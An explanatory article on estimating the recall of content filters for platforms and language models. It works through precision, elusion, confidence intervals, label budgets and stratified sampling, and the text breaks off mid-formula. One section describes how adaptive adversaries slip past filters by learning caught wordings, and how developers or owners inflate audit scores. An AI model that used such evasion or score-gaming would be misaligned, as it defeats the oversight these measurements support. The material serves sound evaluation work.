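# Estimating the recall of AI content filters when adversaries adapt to the evaluation sample

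## What recall measures and who needs to estimate it

A content filter is a machine-learned classifier that removes or blocks items that break a rule, such as a ban on hate speech or on help with cyberattacks. The filter's recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that it catches. Nobody has read everything that goes through a busy system, so people estimate recall by drawing a sample of items, labeling each one, and comparing the labels with what the filter did. The arithmetic is simple, but estimation is difficult because other people may learn which items were sampled, or what the result was, and change what they do.

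Filters work in two main settings. One is social platforms, where the items are users' posts and many filters usually check each one. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) describes hundreds of classifiers, one for each group of policies, that process every status update, video, conversation and user profile. Each classifier gives the item a score between 0 and 1, and the platform typically acts on items that score above a threshold.

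For a language model, the items to be filtered are users' prompts and the model's outputs. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described an early filter at OpenAI that covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some newer filters have a narrower target. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers that monitor conversations with the company's Claude models and block, among other things, help with making chemical weapons. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report on small classifiers that run on the internal activations of Google's Gemini model and flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Such filters are often used with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an account of how the company prepared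 its Astra model for release, describes classifiers used alongside refusals trained into the model and offline detection.

### Catches, misses and the trouble with accuracy

An item is violating if whoever labels it judges that it breaks the rule. The filter either removes or passes each item, violating or not, so there are four possible outcomes. All the usual measures are ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

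Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a deliberately simple filter that shows how far these measures can come apart. They used about 1.7 million comments from CivilComments, an archive of reader comments on news sites. At least ten annotators had judged each comment, and a comment counted as toxic if half of them called it toxic. The filter worked from ten keywords, the ten that a basic statistical model had found most indicative of toxicity. Since every comment already had a label, the true counts were there to be read off. In round numbers, with the remaining cells filled in by subtraction, they are:

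| | Violating | Not violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 33,000 (caught) | 24,000 | 57,000 |
| Passed | 67,000 (misses) | 1,576,000 | 1,643,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,700,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- *Precision* is the share of removed items that are violating: 33,000 of 57,000, or 58%.
- *Recall* is the share of violating items that the filter removed: 33,000 of 100,000, or 33%.
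- *Prevalence* is the share of all items that are violating: 100,000 of 1.7 million, or 5.9%.
- *Elusion* is the share of passed items that are violating: 67,000 of 1,643,000, or 4.1%.

Elusion is a term from legal document review, where lawyers search large collections for the documents relevant to a case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines it as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The term is useful here because the alternative, "false negative rate", has two meanings. Wei and colleagues use it to mean elusion, while Kramár and colleagues, like most people in machine learning, use it to mean the share of violating items that the filter misses. The keyword filter's false negative rate is 4.1% in the first sense and 67% in the second.

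Accuracy is the share of all the filter's decisions that are correct. Here it is 1,609,000 out of 1.7 million, or nearly 95%. That figure alone makes the filter look good, even though it lets through two in three toxic comments. The keywords contribute very little to it, because a filter that removed nothing would be right about every harmless comment and would reach 94.1%.

A filter that flags nothing has an accuracy of one minus the prevalence, so its accuracy is highest where violations are rarest. Markov and colleagues found hateful content involving threats in 0.017% of the prompts that OpenAI sampled, so a filter for that category could pass everything and still be 99.98% accurate. They had the same problem when they audited their annotators, because harmless examples were so plentiful that agreement between annotator and auditor could be arbitrarily high. For this reason, Wei and colleagues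 argue that when the European Union requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, the term should mean precision and recall.

A filter has to be judged on both recall and precision. A filter that removed every comment would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5.9%, and a platform can generally gain some recall and lose some precision by lowering the threshold at which it acts. Wei and colleagues tie the two figures to different rights. Each wrongful removal interferes with somebody's freedom of expression, and each miss is a failure to act against discriminatory content. A single score that combines the two doesn't show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

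All of these measures can count views instead of items, which matters when one post reaches a million people and another reaches nobody. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence at the image-sharing platform Pinterest as the share of a day's views that went to violating content. A post that the filter blocks before anyone sees it collects no views, so this prevalence is close to elusion weighted by audience. It measures users' exposure well but cannot give recall on its own, because a low value may come from a thorough filter or from users who post little that breaks the rules. A count of removals has the opposite gap, since it omits the violating content that the filter missed. Wei and colleagues point out that a rise in hate speech takedowns could reflect more hate speech,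 more moderation or a change in policy.

### Why recall is harder to measure than precision

To estimate precision, someone labels a random sample of the removed items. The full set of removed items is small, and in the keyword example more than half of them are violating, so even a modest sample contains plenty of both violating and non-violating items.

Recall also depends on the number of misses, which are unlabelled among the items the filter passed. In the keyword example, about one passed comment in 25 is a miss. That rate is higher than usual for real traffic; Wei and colleagues give one in a thousand as a typical order of magnitude. Of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% included self-harm, so a labeller who read ten thousand random prompts would expect to find four.

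Recall can be written in terms of quantities that a sample can supply:

recall = (precision × removed) ÷ (precision × removed + elusion × passed)

The filter's logs record how many items it removed and how many it passed. Labels on removed items give precision, and labels on passed items give elusion. For the keyword filter, the numerator of recall is 0.58 × 57,000, or about 33,000 catches. The denominator is those catches plus 0.041 × 1,643,000, or about 67,000 misses.

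The recall estimate is also sensitive to small errors in elusion, because the formula multiplies that rate by the very large number of posts the filter passes. On a hypothetical platform, the filter correctly removes 10,000 posts and passes ten million. If elusion is 0.1%, the filter misses 10,000 violating posts and recall is 50%. If elusion is 0.2%, recall is 33%, and if it is 0.05%, recall is 67%. Someone who labels a thousand passed posts will probably find two violating posts or fewer in any of these cases and can't tell which case holds, so a usable estimate requires far more labels.

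Some substitutes for recall are easier to collect, but they measure something else. User reports are easy to collect, but Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms and that some users do not report content they were looking for. On Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Reports should be even less informative for a language model, where the person who receives a forbidden answer is often the person who asked for it. Developers also publish how rarely their filters affect ordinary users. Anthropic gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That rate is useful to customers, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 0%, the best possible result.

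A third substitute is a purpose-built test set. Kramár and colleagues measure misses on collections of attack prompts and false alarms on separate collections of benign ones. Using a set made up entirely of attacks removes most of the labelling work, because nobody has to search for violations. This gives the filter's recall on that collection. It equals recall on live traffic only if the collection's attacks resemble those users send, in both kind and proportion.

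### Measuring from outside

An evaluator can measure a content filter's recall using only its inputs and verdicts, without examining its weights or code. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critical essay on measurement in legal document review, argues that measuring recall and precision "has little to do with the technology employed for the review". Recall means the same thing whether keywords, a trained model or lawyers did the searching.

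The evaluator needs the filter's verdicts (including the total numbers of items removed and passed), the ability to sample from both groups, and labels from a source other than the filter. If the filter's own verdicts served as labels, every passed item would count as harmless and recall would be 100% by construction. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use the enforcement models' risk scores only to influence which posts enter the sample. A language model, which they check against human experts, decides whether each post is violating. Wei and colleagues are stricter and ask for human labels throughout.

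Estimating recall requires access to removed content, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Wei and colleagues also tried to estimate from outside what share of personal attacks moderation caught on six Reddit communities in December 2022. They could sample the comments that remained visible, but the public records of removed comments were incomplete. They therefore had to assume that every removal was correct, which gave them only an upper bound on recall. For r/legaladvice the bound was about 84%, probably well above the true recall, because moderators there also delete many comments for being off topic. The researchers also couldn't tell automated removals from manual ones, so an outside estimate like this measures the combined performance of whatever software and people made the decisions.

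Sometimes the goal is to measure the recall of several filters combined. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the safety documentation for an image generator, defines recall as the share of violating images that either the prompt filter or the image filter caught, and also gives a detection rate for each layer.

Being able to query a filter is a weaker kind of access. OpenAI offers a free, rate-limited moderation model. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model accepts text and images and returns a yes-or-no flag with scores for each category. Anyone can run a labelled collection through it and compute recall on that collection, but they would not know its recall on the traffic of a company that uses it, because they have not seen that traffic.

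### Who wants the number, and who may react to it

The developer who trains a filter wants its recall in order to compare versions and set thresholds. A platform that runs the filter wants to know how much it misses, and may have little information about this if it bought the filter from a vendor. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes how engineers choosing tools to detect child sexual abuse material typically cannot find out how much AI-generated abuse material a given tool misses. Regulators want a figure they can hold companies to. Outside auditors, including academic researchers, want one that does not rely on the company's word. Wei and colleagues warn that platforms free to pick their own metric and test data could pick whatever makes them look best.

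Several parties also have a motive to respond to the measurement. An evader, who writes or alters violating content to get it past the filter, can learn from a leaked sample which wordings get caught and avoid them. A developer can train on the sampled items or adjust the threshold until the score on them improves, which raises the score faster than recall on other content. The filter's owner, who answers for the result and may or may not be its developer, can give the sampled items special treatment. The customary term for anyone whose next move depends on what they have learned about the sample or its results is "adaptive adversary". The term includes developers who act in good faith. Fixing the misses that an audit found is what the audit is for, but the sample can no longer serve as a test afterward.

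These reactions matter because a random sample describes only the traffic it came from, as handled by the filter running at the time. Dobi and colleagues make this explicit by defining the population as the content that received at least one view on a given day, judged under that day's policy, and they draw a new sample each day. Most readers of a recall figure want to know how much the filter will catch next month, which the sample does not measure.

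The evaluation sample and real traffic can differ even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic, where texts were usually much longer. Kramár and colleagues found that classifiers trained on short prompts did not generalize to long ones. Both results concern training data, but they also imply that recall measured on short prompts would have been wrong for long ones. Evaders change the traffic deliberately, steering towards whatever the filter misses. The improvements that Kramár and colleagues made for long prompts did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the filter.

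Suppose the people who wrote half of the 33,000 comments caught by the keyword filter learn its ten words and start misspelling them, and nothing else changes. The filter now catches 16,500 of 100,000 toxic comments, so its recall falls from 33% to 16.5%, while its accuracy falls only from 94.6% to 93.7%. Rerunning the filter on the old sample would still give a recall of 33%, which remains correct for the original comments. Only a sample of the new comments would reveal the fall in recall.

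## Estimating recall from a random sample

An auditor can fill in the recall formula from the previous section with two random samples, one of removed items to estimate precision, *q*, and one of passed items to estimate elusion, *p*.

Every item within a group needs the same chance of being sampled. That chance can differ between the two groups, and usually should, because misses are much harder to find than catches.

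The counts below will serve as a running example. The filter has handled about a million items, and its true recall is 90%.

| | Violating | Not violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Passed | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The auditor knows only the totals in the last column. Suppose they label 500 removed items and find that 450 are violating. Then q is 0.9, and the estimated number of catches is 9,000. They also label 5,000 passed items and find 5 misses, so p is 0.001 and the estimated number of misses is 1,000. The estimated recall is 9,000 ÷ 10,000, or 90%.

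A sample of 5,000 passed items will contain five misses on average, but fewer than a fifth of samples will contain exactly five. Each miss in the sample stands for 200 in the traffic, so a few more or fewer can change the recall estimate by several percentage points. Two misses would give an estimate of 95.7%, and eight would give 84.9%. About a quarter of samples will be at least this far off, with two or fewer misses or eight or more.

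Almost none of this uncertainty comes from the sample of removed items. With 500 labels, the auditor can estimate that precision is between roughly 87% and 93%, and varying it across that range shifts recall by only about 0.3 points either way. Wei and colleagues point out that precision is statistically difficult to estimate only when it is close to 0 or 1. A company is unlikely to run a filter with precision near 0, and an exact figure is unnecessary when precision is near 1.

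The estimator is also biased slightly upward, because finding too few misses raises the estimate by more than finding too many lowers it. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012), a study of document retrieval, gives a case where the bias is serious. A search retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among 100,000 others. True recall is 25%, but with 100 labels from each group the estimates average 31%. In the running example, the estimates average about 90.2%, so the bias matters much less than the spread.

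### From a count of misses to an interval

Since a single estimate can be this far off, the auditor needs a confidence interval. A 95% interval method should produce ranges that contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. The simplest approach here is to compute an interval for elusion, convert its endpoints into numbers of misses, and put those into the recall formula. Wei and colleagues recommend this when the number of catches is known exactly, and the running example is close enough to that.

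The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the probabilities of drawing each possible count. Suppose the auditor has found 5 misses in 5,000 labels. The upper limit, 0.233%, is the elusion at which a sample would contain five or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit, 0.032%, is the elusion at which it would contain five or more only 2.5% of the time. These limits imply about 2,330 and 325 misses among the million passed items, so the 95% interval for recall runs from 79.4% to 96.5%, which is too wide to tell a filter that misses a fifth of violating content from one that misses a thirtieth.

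The interval most people learn first, the normal interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error of an elusion estimate from *n* labels is √(p(1 − p)/n). This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages from large samples approximately follow a bell curve. The table compares the two methods in the running example, taking the 9,000 catches as known.

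| Misses found in 5,000 labels | Estimated recall | Exact 95% interval | Normal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 92.4% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| 2 | 95.7% | 86.2% to 99.5% | 90.4% to 101.7% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 79.4% to 96.5% | 82.8% to 98.6% |
| 8 | 84.9% | 74.1% to 92.9% | 76.9% to 94.8% |

If the sample contains no misses, the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 100% recall. If it contains one, two or three, the interval's lower limit for elusion is negative, which implies a recall above 100%. This happens because the standard error is calculated from the same count of misses as the estimate. A sample that happens to contain too few misses therefore makes elusion look too low and the estimate look more precise than it is.

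The errors therefore tend to overstate the filter's recall. In the running example, the normal interval contains the true recall about 87% of the time. The whole interval lies above the true recall in 12.5% of samples and below it in only about 0.5%. The exact interval contains the true recall about 98% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in tests of language models. They simulated test results for models with known accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. In their full title, they advise against the normal interval for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but the interval can also be poor in larger samples when the event is rare. An audit with 5,000 labels and five misses still gets a poor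 interval, because the number of misses determines how good the normal approximation is.

The exact interval is wider on average than it needs to be, because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate and usually overshoots. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which works out the standard error at each candidate limit instead of at the estimate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson, which had 95.3% coverage in simulations with 15 to 100 yes-or-no results, against 83.7% for a close relative of the normal interval. In the running example, the Wilson interval for recall is 79.4% to 95.5%, so the choice between Wilson and exact matters much less than avoiding the normal interval.

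### When the sample contains no misses

An auditor who finds no misses can use a shortcut called the rule of three. If elusion is *p*, the chance that *n* random passed items include no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that elusion is below 3/*n*. This one-sided limit is tighter than the limit in the first row of the table above, which is about 3.7/*n* because the exact interval leaves 2.5% at each end.

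Suppose the auditor in the running example labels only 1,000 passed items. There is a 37% chance that the sample has no misses, which would make the estimated recall 100%. In that case, by the rule of three, elusion could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 misses, so the auditor can claim only that recall is at least 75%. With 100 labels, the chance of finding no misses is 90%, and the auditor could then claim only that recall is at least 23%.

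Anyone who reports the estimate without its interval is therefore more likely to report perfect recall if they label a smaller sample, because they are less likely to find a miss. Webber calls this a "perverse incentive" for people who evaluate their own systems. Reporting a lower limit on recall reverses the incentive, because labeling more items without finding a miss raises the limit.

### How many labels are enough

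The same standard error shows roughly how large a sample should be. Suppose the auditor wants the elusion estimate to fall within a fraction *e* of its true value, with 95% confidence. The margin of 1.96 standard errors then has to equal e × p:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = e × p

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (e² × p)

When p is small, halving it doubles the number of labels, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. Wei and colleagues calculated the following costs:

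| Elusion | Labels for 20% relative error | For 10% | For 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

Multiplying n by p gives the number of misses the auditor can expect to find. For a relative error of 20% it is always a little under 100, and for 10% it is just under 400. The target error therefore determines how many misses the auditor needs to find, and the number of labels depends on how much harmless material they have to read to find them. Sampling the suspicious-looking passed items more heavily reduces that reading, as the next section explains.

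The annotator whom Wei and colleagues employed labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour for personal attacks. At that speed, 95,941 labels would take about 160 hours. Labelling as many long conversations with a language model would take much longer.

The bottom right figure is larger than the number of passed items in the running example. The formula assumes an infinite number of items, so it ignores the fact that less uncertainty remains once an auditor has read a large part of the traffic. Dividing n by 1 + n/N, where N is the number of passed items, corrects for this. When N is one million, the 1,535,047 labels fall to about 606,000, and the 95,941 to about 88,000.

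All of these errors are errors in elusion, and the resulting error in recall is smaller. For modest errors, it is about

recall × (1 − recall) × relative error in elusion

A 20% error in elusion therefore changes a recall estimate of 90% by about 1.8 points and one of 50% by about 5 points. For the keyword filter from the previous section, Wei and colleagues calculate that if elusion is known to within 20%, recall is between 28.9% and 37.9%.

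The 20% target is therefore stricter than many audits need. If the auditor in the running example needs to know recall only to within 5 points, the elusion estimate can be off by as much as 56%, and about 12,400 labels are enough. Getting within 2 points takes about 78,000. The original 5,000 labels correspond to a relative error of 88% in elusion. At that sample size the normal approximation behind the formula is poor, so the auditor should use the formula to plan the sample and one of the better intervals to report the result.

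The formula also requires a value for elusion, which is what the auditor is trying to estimate. The auditor can base a guess on a previous audit or a small first sample, but a guess that is too low makes the sample larger than necessary. Webber warns that labelling until the interval looks narrow enough can bias the estimate.

### Which interval works when both parts are estimates

So far the number of catches has been treated as known, but many audits also estimate precision from a small sample, so the interval for recall has to combine two sources of error. Wei and colleagues suggest the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples, with replacement, from the labelled items and recalculates recall for each. However, if the original sample has no misses, neither will any of the new ones, and both ends of the interval are again at 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples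 bootstrap intervals, like normal intervals, contain the true value less often than they should.

Webber tested nine methods built for recall. He simulated collections of documents with a known recall, drew repeated samples from the retrieved and unretrieved parts, and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the truth. He did this in three scenarios:

- The *neutral* scenario has up to four million documents, of which 2% to 80% are relevant.
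- The *legal* scenario has 500,000 to 50 million documents, of which 0.3% to 11.5% are relevant. Webber fitted it to results from the TREC Legal Track, an evaluation exercise for legal search.
- The *small* scenario has at most 10,000 documents, and the samples take in a large share of them.

Average coverage for six of the nine methods was as follows:

| Method | Neutral | Legal | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
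| Recall as a simple proportion | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Normal | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Normal, with 1 added to each count | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Koopman (ratio of two proportions) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Beta-binomial, half prior | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Webber recommends the last one, a Bayesian method. For each group, it starts from a weak assumption called the half prior, equivalent to having already seen half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one, and adds the counts from the sample. This gives a probability for every possible number of relevant documents in the group. The method then uses these probabilities to draw one number for the retrieved group and one for the unretrieved group, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Two other starting assumptions did about as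 well on average, but the half prior gave a slightly more even balance of intervals that were too high and too low.

The legal scenario is the closest to content filtering, because its unretrieved samples often hold few or no relevant documents. The normal interval did badly there, and it also failed on real results. For one team in the 2009 Legal Track, it gave an upper limit of 107% recall, although the team had missed several documents known to be relevant. Webber's preferred method put the team's recall between 45% and 93%. His intervals had good coverage but were still wide, averaging 28 percentage points in the legal scenario.

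Webber's tests do not quite cover the running example. Recall in his legal scenario never exceeds 84%, and the two scenarios with higher recall have at least 2% relevant material, compared with about 1% violating content here. For the sample with five misses, his method gives an interval of roughly 80% to 96%. Over repeated samples from the same traffic, the method's intervals contain the true recall about 93% of the time. That is consistent with his results, because he aimed for 95% coverage on average across many situations, not in each one. Webber says that an exact method is necessary when someone needs guaranteed coverage. A regulator who fines companies for falling below a set recall would need that guarantee.

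He also found that giving 20% of the labels to the retrieved documents and 80% to the unretrieved ones came close to the narrowest possible interval across the cases he tried. When nearly everything removed is violating and misses are rare, the best division is more lopsided. In the running example it is about 1:99, and a 20:80 split would widen the interval by around a tenth. An auditor who also wants a good estimate of precision might accept the wider interval.

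### Labelling a sample of all traffic

The auditor can estimate recall more directly by drawing one random sample from all traffic, both removed and passed, and labeling it. The estimate is the share of harmful items in the sample that the filter removed. This is a simple proportion, so the exact interval applies to it without conversion, and the auditor does not need to know how many items the filter removed or passed in total.

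Lawyers call this the direct method, and many consider it too expensive. e-Discovery Team's *Introducing "ei-Recall"* (2015), a post on a legal search blog, calls the method unworkable when relevant documents are rare, because it then needs tens of thousands of labels. The post also quotes a milder assessment from Grossman and Cormack, who wrote in 2014 that the method is "statistically sound, but is quite burdensome".

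In the running example, the auditor needs about 384 violating items to estimate a recall of 90% to within 3 points. Just under 1% of all items are violating, so finding them takes about 38,800 labels, which is consistent with the figure of tens of thousands. The two-part estimator needs about 35,300 labels for the same accuracy, only 9% fewer.

The two methods need nearly the same number of labels here because both depend on finding misses, which are equally rare with both. In a sample of all traffic, nine in ten of the violating items are catches, so the auditor can estimate the number of catches fairly well without a separate sample. At low recall, catches are scarce too, and sampling the removed items separately saves many labels. To place the keyword filter's recall between about 29% and 38%, the direct method needs around 7,400 labels and the two-part estimator around 3,100.

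Some legal teams use a hybrid called eRecall, which estimates the total number of relevant documents from a sample of the whole collection and the number of misses from a separate sample of the discarded documents. Bill Dimm, in an article on legal document review, argues that eRecall needs as many labels as the direct method for the same certainty. In the running example it does worse than that. With 5,000 labels in each sample, eRecall has a standard error of about 4.7 points, while the two-part estimator gets 4.0 points from 5,500 labels in total. eRecall's extra 4,500 labels go towards estimating the number of violating items in all traffic, where only 1% of items are violating. The two-part estimator looks for catches among the removed items, where nine in ten are violating.

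## Getting the same precision from fewer labels

Every estimator so far makes the auditor read a lot of harmless material, because 999 out of every 1,000 passed items in the running example break no rule. A second classifier can reduce that reading, even if it isn't very accurate. StatsChat (2022), a statistics blog, describes a simple version that uses an imperfect bot detector to help estimate how many Twitter accounts are bots. The researcher checks 500 accounts that the detector classifies as bots and 500 that it classifies as people, instead of 1,000 accounts chosen at random.

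### Sampling in strata

An auditor can do the same with passed items. A second classifier gives each one a score, and the auditor groups items with similar scores into strata. The auditor then labels a random sample from each stratum and weights the results by the size of the strata:

p = Σ (N_h ÷ N) × p_h

Here p is the estimate of elusion, N is the number of passed items, N_h is the number in stratum h, and p_h is the share of that stratum's labelled items that are violating.

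Suppose the classifier puts 10,000 of the million passed items in a high-score stratum, and that stratum contains 800 of the 1,000 misses. The auditor can label 5,000 items.

| Stratum | Passed items | True misses | Labels | Misses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Low score | 990,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 1 |

The 8% miss rate in the high-score sample gives an estimated 800 misses among the 10,000 high-score items. The 0.025% rate in the low-score sample gives about 248 more among the other 990,000. With 9,000 catches and about 1,048 misses, the estimated recall is 89.6%. An auditor who forgot the weights would apply the pooled rate of 81 misses in 5,000 labels to all 1,000,000 passed items and estimate recall at only 36%.

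The variance of the estimate is the sum of the variances from each stratum:

Var(p) = Σ (N_h ÷ N)² × (1 − n_h ÷ N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h) ÷ n_h

where n_h is the number of labels in stratum h. The middle factor is the finite-population correction, which falls to zero when the auditor has labelled the whole stratum. Wei and colleagues square this factor in their appendix, which makes the variance too small in any stratum that the auditor samples heavily.

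With the true rates from the table, the standard error is about 236 misses, compared with 446 for a simple random sample of 5,000. For recall, the standard error is 2.1 points instead of 4.0. A simple random sample would need about 17,500 labels to match that precision.

The low-score stratum has a fifth of the misses but contributes almost 90% of the remaining variance, because each miss found there represents about 250 in the traffic. There is a 45% chance that the stratum's 4,000 labels include no misses, in which case the variance formula gives the stratum a variance of zero, as if it had no misses. If the auditor again finds 80 misses in the high-score stratum, the normal interval for recall runs from 90.4% to 93.4%, which excludes the true value. Webber's warning about normal intervals therefore applies to each stratum separately, even when the full sample contains plenty of misses.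 By the rule of three, the low-score stratum could still hold about 740 misses, and recall could be as low as 85%.

### What a poor classifier costs

The classifier only sorts items into strata. The auditor samples at random within each stratum, so the sample's violating share is right on average, and knows each stratum's size from a count. The sum of these shares, weighted by stratum size, is therefore also right on average, whatever the classifier's scores mean. Wei and colleagues make the same point about classifiers that are inaccurate or unfair to some groups, which can make the estimate less efficient but can't bias it. For this to hold, the auditor must fix the strata without looking at the sample's labels.

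If the classifier assigns scores at random, both strata have an elusion of 0.1%, and the estimate still averages 0.1%. But the auditor has used 1,000 labels on a stratum that holds 1% of the items and only ten of the misses. The standard error rises to 494 misses, about what a simple random sample of 4,100 items would give, so about 900 labels are wasted.

### Dividing the labels between strata

The division that minimizes the variance gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation:

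n_h = n × N_h σ_h ÷ Σ N_k σ_k, where σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h))

In the example, this optimal allocation gives 808 labels to the high-score stratum and 4,192 to the low-score one. Most labels still go to low-score items because there are so many of them, but each high-score item is 19 times as likely to enter the sample. This oversampling accounts for nearly all of the saving. If the auditor split the labels in proportion to stratum size (50 and 4,950), the standard error would be 432 misses, barely lower than without strata.

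The auditor can't calculate the optimal allocation in advance, since it depends on the rates they are trying to estimate. Wei and colleagues approximate it with a pilot. They label a fixed number of items in every stratum, estimate each stratum's standard deviation, and then add labels in strata where the pilot used fewer than the calculated optimum. They also add one imaginary violating item and one imaginary harmless item to each stratum's pilot counts. Otherwise a stratum whose pilot contained no misses would appear to need no further labels.

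When misses are very rare, those imaginary items can distort the allocation. With a pilot of 50 items per stratum, the auditor in the example would probably find no misses among the low-score items, and the imaginary miss would raise their estimated elusion to 1.9%, nearly a hundred times the true rate. The formula would then assign 98% of the labels to that stratum, and the standard error would be 330 misses. A pilot of 500 per stratum would reduce it to about 240, close to the optimum of 235. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, larger pilots also helped at low prevalence, but they wasted labels at high prevalence.

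This method reuses the pilot labels in the final estimate, which can introduce a small bias. A stratum whose pilot contains few misses by chance gets fewer additional labels to correct the low estimate, so estimated elusion tends to be slightly low and estimated recall slightly high. An auditor can avoid this bias by using the pilot labels only to plan the sample.

### The savings on real comments

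Wei and colleagues tested these choices on the keyword filter and the 1.7 million CivilComments comments from the first section. They set aside 100,000 labelled comments to train classifiers and treated the rest as unlabelled, revealing a comment's label only when the sampling method selected that comment. They then calculated how many labels each method needed to estimate the filter's elusion of 4.1% within a given relative error.

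The classifiers were a simple model based on individual words and two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. Each classifier sorted the comments into eight strata of equal size, with a pilot of 50 labels in each stratum.

| Sampling method | Labels for 20% relative error | For 10% | For 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 2,247 | 8,986 | 35,942 |
| Strata from the word model | 1,242 | 4,965 | 19,936 |
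| Strata from DistilBERT | 961 | 3,846 | 15,362 |
| Strata from RoBERTa | 940 | 3,758 | 15,025 |
| RoBERTa, with ideal strata and allocation | 353 | 1,410 | 5,639 |

Wei and colleagues report savings of up to half of the labels. In the table, RoBERTa saves slightly more than that, 58%, and even the word model saves 45%. An auditor could not achieve the saving in the last row, because the researchers used all the labels to find the ideal strata. The counts also exclude the labels used to train the classifiers, which an auditor would have to pay for if no suitable model existed.

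The worst choices of strata in the experiment did no better than simple random sampling. Strata of equal size worked better than strata that each covered an equal range of scores. Adding strata helped at first, but each one needed its own pilot, and with too many strata the pilots used up the labels that stratifying had saved.

The recommendation to use equal-sized strata comes from data in which about 1 in 25 passed comments was a miss. In the running example, the top eighth would contain 125,000 items, and fewer than 1% of them would be violating even if they included all 1,000 misses. When misses are this rare, an auditor would probably do better with a much narrower top stratum, like the one in the first table.

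### Six Reddit communities

The Reddit study by Wei and colleagues tests whether the method still works with a classifier trained on different material. They trained RoBERTa on personal attacks from one community, r/changemyview, and used it to sort comments from six others. For each of the six, they collected up to 100,000 visible comments and labelled 400 of them, 50 from each of eight strata. They used these labels to estimate elusion and calculate how large a full sample would need to be.

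| Community | Elusion | Labels needed, simple random | Labels needed, stratified | Recall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.8% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.3% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 83.6% |

The savings run from 15% on r/wow to 42% on r/pcmasterrace, less than on CivilComments but still worth having from a borrowed classifier.

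The recall figures are the upper bounds described in the first section, which treat every removal as correct. The bound is still informative for r/politics, where moderators and software removed 0.77% of comments and 7% of the visible ones were personal attacks, so recall can't have been much above 10%.

The 95% intervals that Wei and colleagues give for these estimates are too narrow. For r/legaladvice, they put elusion within 0.25 percentage points of 1.5%, but by their own calculation that margin requires 5,027 labels, and they had 400. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 400 labels should give a margin of roughly 0.9 points. The bound on recall would then lie between about 76% and 93%, not between 81% and 86% as they report. This weakens their argument that a few hours of labelling would let Reddit report recall, though it doesn't affect the comparison between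 stratified and random sampling.

### Giving each item its own chance

In a stratified sample, every item in a stratum has the same chance of entering the sample, called its inclusion probability. An auditor can instead give each item its own inclusion probability, as long as they record it. A sampled item with a one-in-ten chance then counts as ten items, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as a thousand. This weighting gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) describes it as the standard way to correct for sampling suspicious items more often.

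Pinterest samples this way every day to measure prevalence. Dobi and colleagues give each post a weight based on its views that day and a risk score from the platform's enforcement models:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

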